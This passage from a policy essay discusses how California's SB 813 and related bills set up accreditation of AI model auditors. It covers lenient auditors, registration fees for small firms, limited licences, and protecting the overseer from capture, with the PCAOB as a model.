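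The law can also give developers a reason to look for lenient auditors. An early draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers a complete defence to some lawsuits, and a later draft would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm, so a developer can present its audit in court but the injured person can still show that the audit was poor.

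### Immature methods, small firms and capture

The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows the best way to evaluate a frontier model. If a 2025 rule had required the original FrontierMath problems, evaluators would have had to keep using a test that Epoch later found full of errors. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that SB 813 would have relied on a seven-person commission, while established standards bodies gather thousands of experts over many years (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). Lawmakers dropped the commission from the final law.

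Years of consensus-building would be too slow for AI, but a law doesn't have to name particular tests. It can require the evaluator to show that its test measures what the report claims, and leave the choice of test to guidance that experts revise every few months. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria "regularly" but sets no deadline. An earlier version required an annual review, which would have been better. Rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and signatures can start now, since other professions have tested them for decades.

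Registration fees could be harder on small firms. California's agency estimated that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors shared a $5 million bill equally, each would pay $100,000. A large accounting firm could easily cover that, but a group of five researchers might have to cut a position. Fees that rise with revenue would reduce the burden on small firms.

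Limited licences would also help small firms. SecureBio could qualify for biological tests alone, without hiring cybersecurity staff or building the administration of a large audit firm. The licence might allow it to contribute to an AAL-2 audit under an accredited lead, but not to sign the whole report. New firms could also get provisional licences for low-risk work, with an inspector reading their first three reports. A regulator should not lower the standard for a test because the firm is small, since a missed biological risk is equally dangerous whatever the firm's size.

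Capture is the hardest objection to answer, because politicians, developers or the evaluators themselves can influence an overseer. The PCAOB is an example of the political risk. The SEC replaced the PCAOB's entire board around the start of 2018 and removed its chairman in 2021, and another chair left in 2025 at the request of the SEC's new head. An overseer of AI evaluators whose leaders change with each administration might treat companies the president favours leniently.

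The governor would have appointed five of the seven members of the commission originally proposed in SB 813. After the campaign group Encode objected, the bill's author agreed to give each house of the legislature one appointment. Lawmakers later dropped the commission and left the criteria to an agency under the governor. That agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it only has to consider their advice.

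Brundage and colleagues suggest giving several governments the power to appoint and remove board members, and reserving a significant share of seats for people from outside both AI and auditing. The PCAOB's founding law requires exactly two of its five board members to be accountants. An AI oversight board could similarly have seven seats, with one for evaluators, one for developers, and five for people with experience in fields such as medicine, insurance, security and consumer protection. Evaluators could still explain which tests work, but they could not outvote everyone else on questions about evaluation.

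The overseer's income needs the same protection. Listed companies and brokers must fund the PCAOB under a formula, so a company cannot cut its contribution after an inspection finds fault with its auditor. Developers could fund an AI overseer the same way if the law fixed the levy and no developer could withhold it.
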